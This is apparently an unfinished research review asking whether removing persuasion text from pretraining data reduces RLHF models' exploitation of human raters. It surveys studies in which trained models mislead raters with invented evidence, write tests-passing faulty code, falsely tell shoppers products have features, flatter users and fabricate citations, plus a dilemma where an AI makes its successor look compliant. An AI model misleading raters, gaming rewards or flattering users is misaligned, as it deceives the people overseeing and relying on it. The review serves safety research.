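# Measuring whether removing persuasion knowledge from training data reduces exploitation of human raters

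## What is being tested, and why might it work?

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, which can teach a model to win approval for wrong answers. One proposed remedy is to remove text about persuasion and manipulation from the model's initial training data, on the theory that a model that has read less about swaying people will be worse at swaying its raters. No published study appears to have tested the whole process by training one model with such text and one without, then comparing how often raters approve each model's wrong answers. The arguments for and against the remedy draw on experiments with parts of the process, many of them about mathematics or code.

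A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token across a huge corpus of web pages, books and code, which includes advertisements, sermons, sales manuals and psychology textbooks. A freshly pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions helpfully. Developers train it to do so later, largely through feedback training. The model writes answers, each answer receives a score that reflects what people approve of, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater is anyone whose judgement of the output feeds into training or evaluation, whether a paid contractor or a user clicking a thumbs-up. Filtering means removing chosen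 documents or tokens from the corpus before pretraining.

### A rater with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave raters a reading task. Each rater saw a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, a question about it, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it had chosen. The rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right, which was far too little time to read the whole passage carefully. One question asked whether the Belphins, who govern the Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. The correct answer is robots. After feedback training, the model answered that they are aliens, and supported this with fragments of the story and a confident remark that Belphins breathe a different air. The rater accepted the answer because the model "provides the evidence needed". Before feedback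 training, the model had given the same wrong answer with a weaker quotation, and the rater had noticed that the quotation did not support it.

Showing that the rater was mistaken requires a gold label, which is the best available verdict on whether an output is correct. For these passages, it came from three to five readers with no time limit. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct, and the Belphin answer is one such output.

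The rater in this example evaluated the model after training. Having people judge every answer during training would cost too much, so developers usually collect a sample of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Its predictions then serve as the score. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish between the reward developers want (correctness), the reward a hurried human gives, and the cheap proxy used in training. A model can exploit the proxy without fooling anybody. They cite a summariser that was trained on an automatic word-overlap score and produced barely readable summaries. Exploitation is more worrying when the reward model has learned a weakness from its raters, because an answer that exploits that weakness will fool people too.

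### What counts as exploitation

Rater exploitation means gaining a rater's approval through the rater's errors or weaknesses rather than through a better answer. A good argument for the right answer also wins approval, and nobody wants to filter that out. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion does this openly, with reasons and evidence. Manipulation does it covertly, by exploiting vulnerabilities in how the person decides, and deception is manipulation that works by inducing false beliefs. They concede that there may be no clear boundary, for instance when someone uses true facts selectively. The Belphin answer is a borderline case of this kind, because it uses fragments of a real story to support a false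 conclusion. With the gold label, an experimenter can count the wrong answers that raters approve without having to classify each argument.

When a rater accepts a wrong answer, the cause may be plain error rather than exploitation. The model may have misread the story, and a tired rater may have missed the mistake, without training having favoured anything misleading. Evidence of exploitation therefore comes from comparing how often raters accept wrong answers before and after feedback training. If they do so more often afterwards, on the same questions and with the same time allowed, something in the training has made the errors harder to catch.

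Sycophancy is narrower than exploitation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied belief even when this conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. That is one way to exploit a rater who has revealed an opinion. The Belphin rater had expressed none, so a test for sycophancy alone would have missed the case.

### The corpus account

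The hypothesis is that a model learns persuasion techniques from its training data and then uses them in some of the answers it samples during feedback training. Raters, or the reward model standing in for them, would score these answers highly, and training would make them more frequent. Filtering is meant to limit what the model learns about persuasion, so that fewer sampled answers use these techniques and get reinforced.

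The last two links have a simple mathematical form. Suppose that before feedback training a fraction $p$ of the model's answers to some question are exploitative. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Write $m_1$ for the average of that multiplier over exploitative answers and $m_0$ for its average over the others. Their result then rearranges to

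$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}=\frac{m_1}{m_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Filtering can reduce exploitation in two ways. It can lower $p$ by making the model attempt manipulation less often (propensity), or it can lower $m_1$ by making the attempts clumsier, so that they change what people believe or do less (efficacy). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter cuts $p$ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If $m_1/m_0$ is 50, exploitative answers end up at 34% without the filter and 5% with it. If stronger optimisation pushes the ratio to 5,000, the same filter only reduces them from 98% to 83%.

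The formula overstates what the optimiser can do, though, because it accounts for every possible answer, however rare, while real training uses only a handful of samples. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied a common algorithm that draws a group of answers to one prompt, eight in this case, and reinforces those that beat the group's average. It showed that a prompt pushes the model towards whichever kind of answer has the higher expected reward, and only while its group is likely to contain both kinds. A tactic that appears once in 100 answers will be in about 8% of such groups. One that appears once in 1,000 will be in fewer than 1%, and a finite training run may never learn it.

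The nearest experimental support comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), a study using arithmetic puzzles. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen's answers already showed habits such as checking results and abandoning dead ends, while Llama's mostly did not. The researchers then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in those habits, and trained a control on the same amount of text with almost none of them. After the same reinforcement learning, the Llama trained on habit-rich text performed about as well as Qwen, while the control improved little. The researchers conclude that reinforcement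 learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories".

That is the kind of effect the corpus account depends on, though in another domain. But the experiment added text to a finished model rather than removing text from an original corpus. Solving a number puzzle also takes a fairly specific procedure, whereas many wordings might lead someone with only three minutes to check an answer to accept a wrong one.

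### The reward account

The rival view is that training for rater approval can be enough to produce exploitation. A model's answers vary at random in small ways. One might include a statistic, while another drops a caveat or quotes a line of the passage. If raters slightly prefer some of these variants when the answer is wrong, training will favour them, and after enough rounds the model will have learned a technique without needing to read about it.

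In an early case, a system learned to fool human raters without training on any text. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a system that began by acting at random and improved as a person chose between pairs of short video clips of its behaviour. One simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to place its manipulator between the object and the camera so that it only looked like it was grasping it. The rater couldn't judge depth well on a flat screen, so the developers added visual cues to the scene.

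A robot arm has far fewer options than a writer of English, so this is limited evidence about language. But a pretrained language model doesn't start from random movement. Even a heavily filtered one can still quote, cite figures and sound confident, because ordinary explanatory prose does all of that. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a bluff about this simple. They asked models whether a program was correct, and rewarded the answer "correct" without checking it. When the expected reward for honestly reporting a bug was too low, models often drifted into calling buggy programs correct. An automatic checker took the place of a human rater, so no person was fooled, but the bluff needed only the word "correct", which no filter could have removed.

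Research on persuasion also suggests that the filter may have little effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an instruction to supply information made a model 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did, and strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to persuade more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI system's advantage over human experts disappeared when the researchers limited its output, and that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. If persuasion depends mainly on the number of claims, a model needs facts and fluency, and a persuasion filter would leave both in place. However, these studies measured persuasion in conversation, which is somewhat different from persuading a rater who has the source text on the screen.

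On a weaker version of the reward account, the corpus matters but probably no filter will remove enough. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models on known mixtures of mathematical data and found that reinforcement learning quickly settled on the style of one source and suppressed the others. In one run, the style that took over had supplied only 28% of answers at the start, while the style it displaced had supplied 62%. Making a pattern less common evidently does not guarantee that it won't take over. It is unclear how rare the pattern would have to be, but Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, give one measurement. Their 100-million-parameter models had to apply arithmetic skills to problems told in a different setting. Reinforcement learning failed when that setting made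 up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, and worked once the share reached 1%. There is no reason to expect the same threshold for persuasion, but if one exists, the success of filtering depends heavily on recall, the share of all target text that the classifier finds.

### What each account predicts

The two accounts disagree about what should happen when a filtered and an unfiltered model, otherwise alike, go through the same feedback training.

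| | Corpus account | Reward account |
|---|---|---|
| Early in feedback training | Raters accept fewer wrong answers from the filtered model | Little difference, or a short delay |
| After long or intense feedback training | The filtered model still misleads raters less | The two models converge |
| Tactics | The filtered model rarely uses textbook techniques such as false urgency | Both models find tactics that fit their particular raters' blind spots |
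| After a small dose of persuasion text, then more feedback training | The filtered model's false positive rate climbs towards the unfiltered level | Little changes |

If the filtered model has a lower false positive rate (how often raters approve wrong answers) at the end of training, the filter may have worked, or the experimenters may have stopped before the model caught up. They therefore need to track the rate throughout training and under more than one strength of optimisation. Lower overall approval wouldn't show that the filter worked either, because the filtered model might just be worse at arguing for correct answers.

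### Three kinds of persuasion text

"Persuasion knowledge" is what a model has learned about how people are influenced, and it can come from different kinds of documents. A handbook of sales technique explains how influence works, while a fundraising letter or a scam email uses influence, usually without explaining it. A psychology paper may report errors of judgement, such as a tendency to trust confident speakers, without recommending any technique. A filter could remove any of these and leave the others, and the two accounts give different reasons to care about each.

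Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can change how it acts, even without examples of that behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues further trained models on invented documents that described Claude, Anthropic's model, as prone to reward hacking, which means earning reward by violating the intent of a request. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking. In the largest model of one series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents with the opposite message lowered it to 3.5%. More realistic later training removed most of the effect. These documents are only loosely comparable to a sales handbook, because they made claims about the model's own character and ran to as much as 150 million tokens.

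Examples may matter more for the corpus account, because they give the model a pattern of wording it can copy. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on worked solutions that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers, it later improved as much as it did after training on correct ones, so the improvement depended on the pattern of the text rather than its correctness. Examples of influence are also the most scattered of the three kinds of material, appearing in reviews, opinion columns and novels, which makes them harder for a classifier to find and more damaging to remove.

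Facts about human error would help a model guess what a rater will overlook, but it can learn much the same thing from the reward. In the programming half of their study, Wen and colleagues found that raters typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write faulty programs that also passed tests the raters later made up themselves.

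## Does training on human feedback teach models to mislead their raters?

If training on human feedback doesn't make models more likely to mislead raters, the filtered and unfiltered models will perform alike, and an experimenter won't know whether the filter failed or there was no added exploitation to reduce. So it matters how large the effect is in an unfiltered model. Only one published experiment appears to have measured this directly with human raters, and critics have since found serious faults in how its models were trained.

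### Forty-five raters

The Belphin question came from this experiment, for which Wen and colleagues collected about 150 hours of human judgements on two tasks. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of long passages, and the programming problems from APPS, a set of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 tests each. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelancing site Upwork. For the programming task, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups had passed a trial round in which the researchers dropped people who judged carelessly or simply agreed with the model. The reading raters had an incentive to be accurate, since they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

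The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each. The researchers first trained them to imitate example answers or programs, then used reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained to predict people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages, and a general one, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. In programming, the reward for passing two simple tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different raters' verdicts.

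| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Rater error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the models' output after training, although its correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, raters choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in that rate can't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

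Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. The raters also didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The estimates are fairly imprecise, though. The sampling procedure left about 100 questions per task on which both versions of the model were wrong, so by a rough calculation the margin of error on the 24-point rise is about ±13 points.

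Raters' explanations of their verdicts give some idea of how the models misled them. Before feedback training, the reading model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. One argument began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the model argued more consistently for the wrong answer and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that one rater cited as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on writing tests. One faulty program written after training passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The earlier model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the first test the rater tried. Filtering sales manuals and propaganda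 out of the training data would still leave models able to use most of these tactics.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for correctness. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. So reinforcement learning doesn't produce the effect on its own; the reward must also be one that the model can get with a wrong answer.

### A passage the model could not read

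Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the training program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. When given both versions, GPT-4o judged that the shortened one no longer contained enough to settle the question in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument to be scored, without any of the passage.

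So the model usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model, which couldn't check the answer, could score only how convincing an argument sounded by itself. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. The reward also rose, so the gain in approval now came at least partly from correct answers.

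Wen replies that the reward model lacked the article by design. People with little time cannot check a long article, Wen argues, so a reward model without it imitates the weak supervision that developers really have. Wen adds that popular training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still face the problem. An appendix table in the original paper does omit the article from the reward model's listed inputs, though without comment.

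The first part of this reply has some merit, because a lot of real feedback comes from people who check very little. But the raters in the experiment could see the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The cuts to the model's own input are harder to defend. Hurried raters are a reason to expect a flawed reward, but they don't justify hiding the answer from the model being trained, because a model that can't find out what is true can only get better at sounding right.

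The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and recruited no human raters. They had an academic budget, and each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They didn't retrain the programming model. The cuts affected only about a third of the programming problems, so that result is less damaged than the reading ones. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern they were looking for, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. The older model or one of the smaller fixes must therefore have mattered too, although the critique's summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the information the cuts removed.

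That pattern is also too strict a test for rater exploitation. If a model's accuracy stays flat while its wrong answers become more convincing, it will mislead more people, and this is roughly what the original experiment found. The repaired model still got 28% of its questions wrong, and nobody has checked whether those wrong answers had become more persuasive. The critique doesn't invalidate the human measurements, since real people did accept more wrong answers. But it no longer follows that ordinary, competent feedback training would have the same effect, or one nearly as large.

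### The shopper who can't see the specifications

In another group of experiments, the model sees facts that are hidden from the person giving feedback. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shopping assistant sees a table of features for three products, while the shopper sees the prices at most. The shopper asks for something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution, then decides what to buy and rates the conversation. The purchase is scored separately: −1 if the product lacks the feature, 0 if the shopper buys nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that has it. As the researchers trained the assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose and the average purchase score fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. One trained assistant recommended two televisions as 8K when none of the three was.

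*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what these assistants claimed. Before feedback training, Llama-3-8B said that the cheapest product had the requested feature in 11.8% of cases where its table showed that it didn't, and in 20.9% of cases where the table didn't specify. After training, the figures were 67.9% and 84.5%. The researchers also estimated what the model treated as true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates suggested that its information about the products had not become much less accurate, but that its claims no longer reflected that information as closely. Statements that were literally true but misleading rose by 57.8% in the shopping task, but by only 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. Much of the change may therefore have been specific to the setting in which the model was trained.

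These effects are very large, but a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and supplied the ratings instead of a human. Another model labelled the misleading statements, and when people labelled some of them too, they agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The results measure how training affects a trusting simulated customer, not the false positive rate for human raters.

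Liang and colleagues' comparison of two reward schemes is more relevant to the filtering question. They trained the same starting model on ratings that the simulated shopper gave after learning how the purchase would turn out. Outcomes then improved along with satisfaction, and in a follow-up study with real people this version also did better on both measures than the one trained on immediate ratings. The two assistants had identical pretraining, so the difference came from the reward, which fits the reward account from the previous section. A model doesn't need training text about persuasion to learn to say that a television has a feature when the customer can't check, and a filtered model would presumably learn this just as quickly. A test of filtering should therefore use a task in which the rater has some evidence that the model must overcome.

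### How much do people reward flattery?

Flattery is a more plausible target for a filter, because it depends on some sense of what pleases people. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. Some forms of sycophancy increased as the reward model chose from more answers, and the reward model for Claude 2 picked more sycophantic answers than a version meant to avoid them. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer agreeing with a mistaken belief to a correct one. But Wen and colleagues point out that the answers in that human study came from a model explicitly instructed to deceive, so the study is evidence that raters have this weakness but doesn't show that a model in training would discover it on its own.

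The weakness also seems milder than people often suppose. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large datasets of human choices between answers, and used a model to grade how strongly each answer validated what the user had said. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Part of the gap was harmless, since people often preferred agreement with claims that were true.

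When the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a large difference that the averages hide. The general reward model in the reading experiment used votes from Chatbot Arena. Two laboratories running the same filtering study could therefore start with quite different amounts of exploitation if they trained their reward models on different public datasets.

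Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how much such a preference affects a model through training. They trained a three-billion-parameter model against an automated judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with the values emphasised agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the other. This is a modest difference, given that the researchers deliberately chose values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy.

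The most recent work with human participants measures approval without training a model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model, which differed only in their hidden instructions. On a separate benchmark where a simulated user kept pushing false answers, the version told to put accuracy first finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, against 59.6% for the ordinary version. But its average satisfaction rating from the participants was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. The two versions told to flatter were rated no higher than the ordinary one. Taken at face value, these ratings suggest that training for approval would push a model away from the accurate style, but that making an already agreeable model more agreeable would do little to raise approval. However,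 people may have rated the accurate version lower because it sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement.

The best-known case outside a laboratory is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days of its release because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations and a small trial with users looked good.

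This is exploitation on a commercial scale, in the sense that approval went up as the answers got worse. It is a poor baseline because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish how often users accepted wrong answers. It also involved users, whose incentives differ from those of paid raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in real products, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues have produced the same behaviour with simulated users. The critics doubt that experiments so far show how often it happens when paid annotators supply the feedback.

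### A rise that starts too early

Feedback may account for little of the change between a pretrained model and a finished one, even when that change is large. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, preregistered hypotheses and analyses, then put 900 questions to twelve openly available models, which were copies saved at successive stages in the training of three systems. Some questions asked about real but little-cited works that a model was unlikely to have memorised. On these, the estimated share of responses containing a made-up citation rose from 4.8% for the pretrained models to 56.7% at the end of training. With three more models added, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

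False references might exploit a rater who doesn't check sources. Naboulsi tested this with a simple scoring model that saw only surface features of the citations. It scored the finished models' responses higher than the pretrained models' 86% of the time, but only 51.6% of the time, close to chance, when both responses had the same number of citations. A careless rater would apparently reward the number of references and pay little attention to how scholarly they looked.

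But most of the increase had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, before any training that rewards approval. After this stage, the odds of a fabricated citation across all the questions were about ten times those of the pretrained models, and after each later stage they were about seventeen times as high as the pretrained models'. Pretrained models seldom cite anything, so some of the increase comes from models citing more often. Naboulsi, whose study involved no human raters, concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since models that have learned to follow instructions might invent sources simply because someone asked for them.

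A filtering study should take its "before" measurement immediately after supervised fine-tuning. An experimenter who instead compared the pretrained model with the finished one would wrongly attribute habits learned from the fine-tuning examples to feedback training. If the filter changed how the model responded to those examples, the experimenter would also mistake that change for a reduction in exploitation.

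### What a filtering study can assume

In the direct human evidence, the false positive rate rose by 18 to 24 points, but the setup gave the reading model little chance of being right. Nobody has shown raters the repaired model's answers, so the rise without that fault could be anywhere from zero to a similar size. The three-point effect of training on sycophancy suggests the lower part of that range, although it measures a different behaviour under an automated judge. A reasonable plan would assume a rise of about five points and treat 24 as the optimistic case.

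The choice makes a great difference to the size of the study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two false positive rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

$$n=\frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent verdicts on wrong answers from each model. Suppose the rate starts at 41% and the filter removes half of the rise. If feedback training takes the unfiltered model to 65%, the filtered one reaches 53%, and about 260 verdicts per model are enough. If the unfiltered model only reaches 46%, the filtered one reaches 43.5%, and the study needs about 6,200. At the rates paid for the reading task, the cost of judging both models goes from around $1,000 to somewhere between $19,000 and $37,000. That is before adding the correct answers that raters also have to see, since they would otherwise learn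 to reject everything.

A published figure can't replace a baseline measured on the experimenter's own unfiltered model, because the baseline depends on the preference data, the time allowed, the reward model's inputs and the model being trained. The dispute over the reading task shows how much a few lines of code can change it. The natural measure of success is the share of the increase in the false positive rate that the filter removes, $1-\Delta_F/\Delta_U$, where $\Delta_F$ and $\Delta_U$ are the increases for the filtered and unfiltered models. This share is mostly noise when $\Delta_U$ is close to zero.

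The unfiltered half of the experiment can be run first. The experimenter applies supervised fine-tuning to an unfiltered model and has people judge its answers, then applies feedback training and has them judge again. Both the model and the reward model should see the whole passage, so that honest answers can earn the reward. Training a second copy on correctness alone would show how much of any rise in accepted wrong answers comes from the flawed reward. If raters accept no more wrong answers after feedback training than before, there is no reason to pretrain a filtered model for that task.

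## What happens when other kinds of text are removed from or added to training data?

No one appears to have published the full test of a persuasion filter as of early December 2026. *Building safer AI from the ground up* proposes something similar, using language models to delete or rewrite examples of undesirable behaviour before pretraining, but its author had no time to train a model. The nearest experiments changed the training text about AI, reward hacking or contested political claims. They give some idea of whether training text affects how often a model attempts something (propensity), how well the attempt works (efficacy), or both.

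### A model that has read little about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest in design to a persuasion filter. The researchers removed text from a corpus and pretrained a new model on the rest. They suspected that models behave badly partly because so much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, depicts AI behaving badly.

The researchers compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality material in a final stage of pretraining called midtraining. One model was trained on the unmodified corpus. For another, a keyword filter removed every document that mentioned terms such as OpenAI or HAL 9000, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "manipulates". The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers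 replaced by repeating documents they had kept. The other two models were trained on the full corpus plus about 1% of invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a dilemma for an AI and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or pass on its own values and make the successor look compliant. The invented documents covered the same scenarios as 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503, based on a textbook, had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns give results on the main questions after later training.

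| Training text | Main questions | Held-out questions | After later training, no system prompt | After later training, told it is an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 41% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 31% |
| Unfiltered plus good examples | 9% | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| Unfiltered plus bad examples | 51% | 40% | 27% | 27% |

In later training, the models first imitated about two million example conversations, then went through direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the better of two ready-made answers. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the filtered model's advantage fell from 14 points to 4. But the test before later training had begun by telling the models that they were AIs, so the last column is the fairer comparison, and it shows that the advantage was still about 10 points. Filtering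 mattered much less once a model had also read the good examples. After later training, filtered and unfiltered versions of that model scored within about three points of each other.

Removing text can change a model's answers, and the change can outlast at least some later training. But each result comes from a single pretraining run. The reported error margins of about two points reflect variation in how the researchers worded and ordered the options, and don't measure how much two identically trained models would differ by chance. On a personality test given before later training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on undesirable traits such as Machiavellianism. Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned little about how an AI should behave and was answering closer to random.

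### Choosing an option and misleading a person

The model only picks option A or B and doesn't try to persuade anyone, so the questions can't measure efficacy. They are also a doubtful guide to propensity, because the bad option is so easy to recognise. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Rater exploitation rarely involves such a plain choice. The model that called the Belphins aliens wrote arguments, and training reinforced the ones that scored well, without the model ever having to choose between honesty and deceit.

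A model can also mislead people with claims it doesn't recognise as false. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to persuade. In one example, the model argues an 1804 murder case before a judge, using a list of the evidence on record. The researchers attribute the fabrications that appeared during training partly to deception, in which the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support a claim, and partly to hallucination. A question about whether to deceive would not detect the hallucinated fabrications.

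The questions were about how an AI would behave, and the filter also removed the stories and essays about AI from which a model learns how "an AI" behaves. A sales manual describes what persuades customers and seldom mentions AI, so removing it might weaken a model's arguments without changing any of its answers on this test.

There is direct evidence that the answers don't carry over to other behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training models about the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the invented documents, about either good or bad AIs, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On five of seven tests of open-ended chat, which included one built from real ChatGPT conversations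 that tend to elicit deception, the models trained on documents about good and bad AIs scored about the same. On a sixth, the model trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better. In agentic tests, the two models' average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on neither set.

This replication added documents rather than removing them, so it doesn't show how Tice and colleagues' filter would affect a model's behavior in open conversation. But it gives good reason to doubt that a 14-point change on two-option questions would lead raters to accept fewer wrong answers.

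### Teaching a model to argue

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well model-written arguments persuade people, using 835 participants in the United States. Each participant gave an opinion on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation or grant statehood to Puerto Rico. After reading a short text on each issue for at least 45 seconds, they gave their opinion again. Some read neutral texts. The others read arguments that GPT-4 or one of three versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote to suit their age, politics and values.

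The researchers built the three versions in sequence. They started with a copy of Llama that had been altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites. They then fine-tuned the result on claims paired with persuasive arguments. Finally, they applied preference optimisation, using pairs of arguments in which one had changed readers' minds more than the other.

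| Text | Average attitude change |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy text | 0.103 |
| The same model after persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments raised attitude change by d = 0.30 over the conspiracy stage, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among participants. Preference optimisation added d = 0.03. Because the stages came in a fixed order, these results don't support the corpus account, in which text teaches persuasion and feedback adds almost nothing.

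Every version trained on persuasive arguments had first been trained on conspiracy websites, and the researchers did not test the model before either stage. Training on conspiracy pages may have made its arguments worse, in which case part of the later gain is recovery. The researchers also did not give a control model the same amount of extra training on competent but unpersuasive prose. The improvement could therefore come from learning to write a short, tidy argument about an assigned claim, which a persuasion filter would hardly affect.

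Preference optimisation had little chance of showing an effect. It came last, after the model had already trained on the same collection of arguments ten times, and it used a learning rate at least ten times lower than the previous stage. It also relied on a fixed set of arguments, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model try its own and learn which ones work. With about 175 people per group, the 95% interval around d = 0.03 runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so a useful gain remains possible. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for equivalence or preregister the study.

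The result for GPT-4 is also odd. It had a persuasive prompt and the participants' profiles, yet it moved people no more than neutral text did, which conflicts with earlier research on personalised persuasion. The estimated gain from the persuasive stage was 0.146 for people with low initial agreement but only 0.019 for those with high initial agreement, perhaps because people who already agreed had little room to move up the scale. The study shows that training on a modest amount of text can make a small model's arguments more effective with real people, but it is unclear how much of that effect came from persuasion knowledge.

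### Documents that describe a habit

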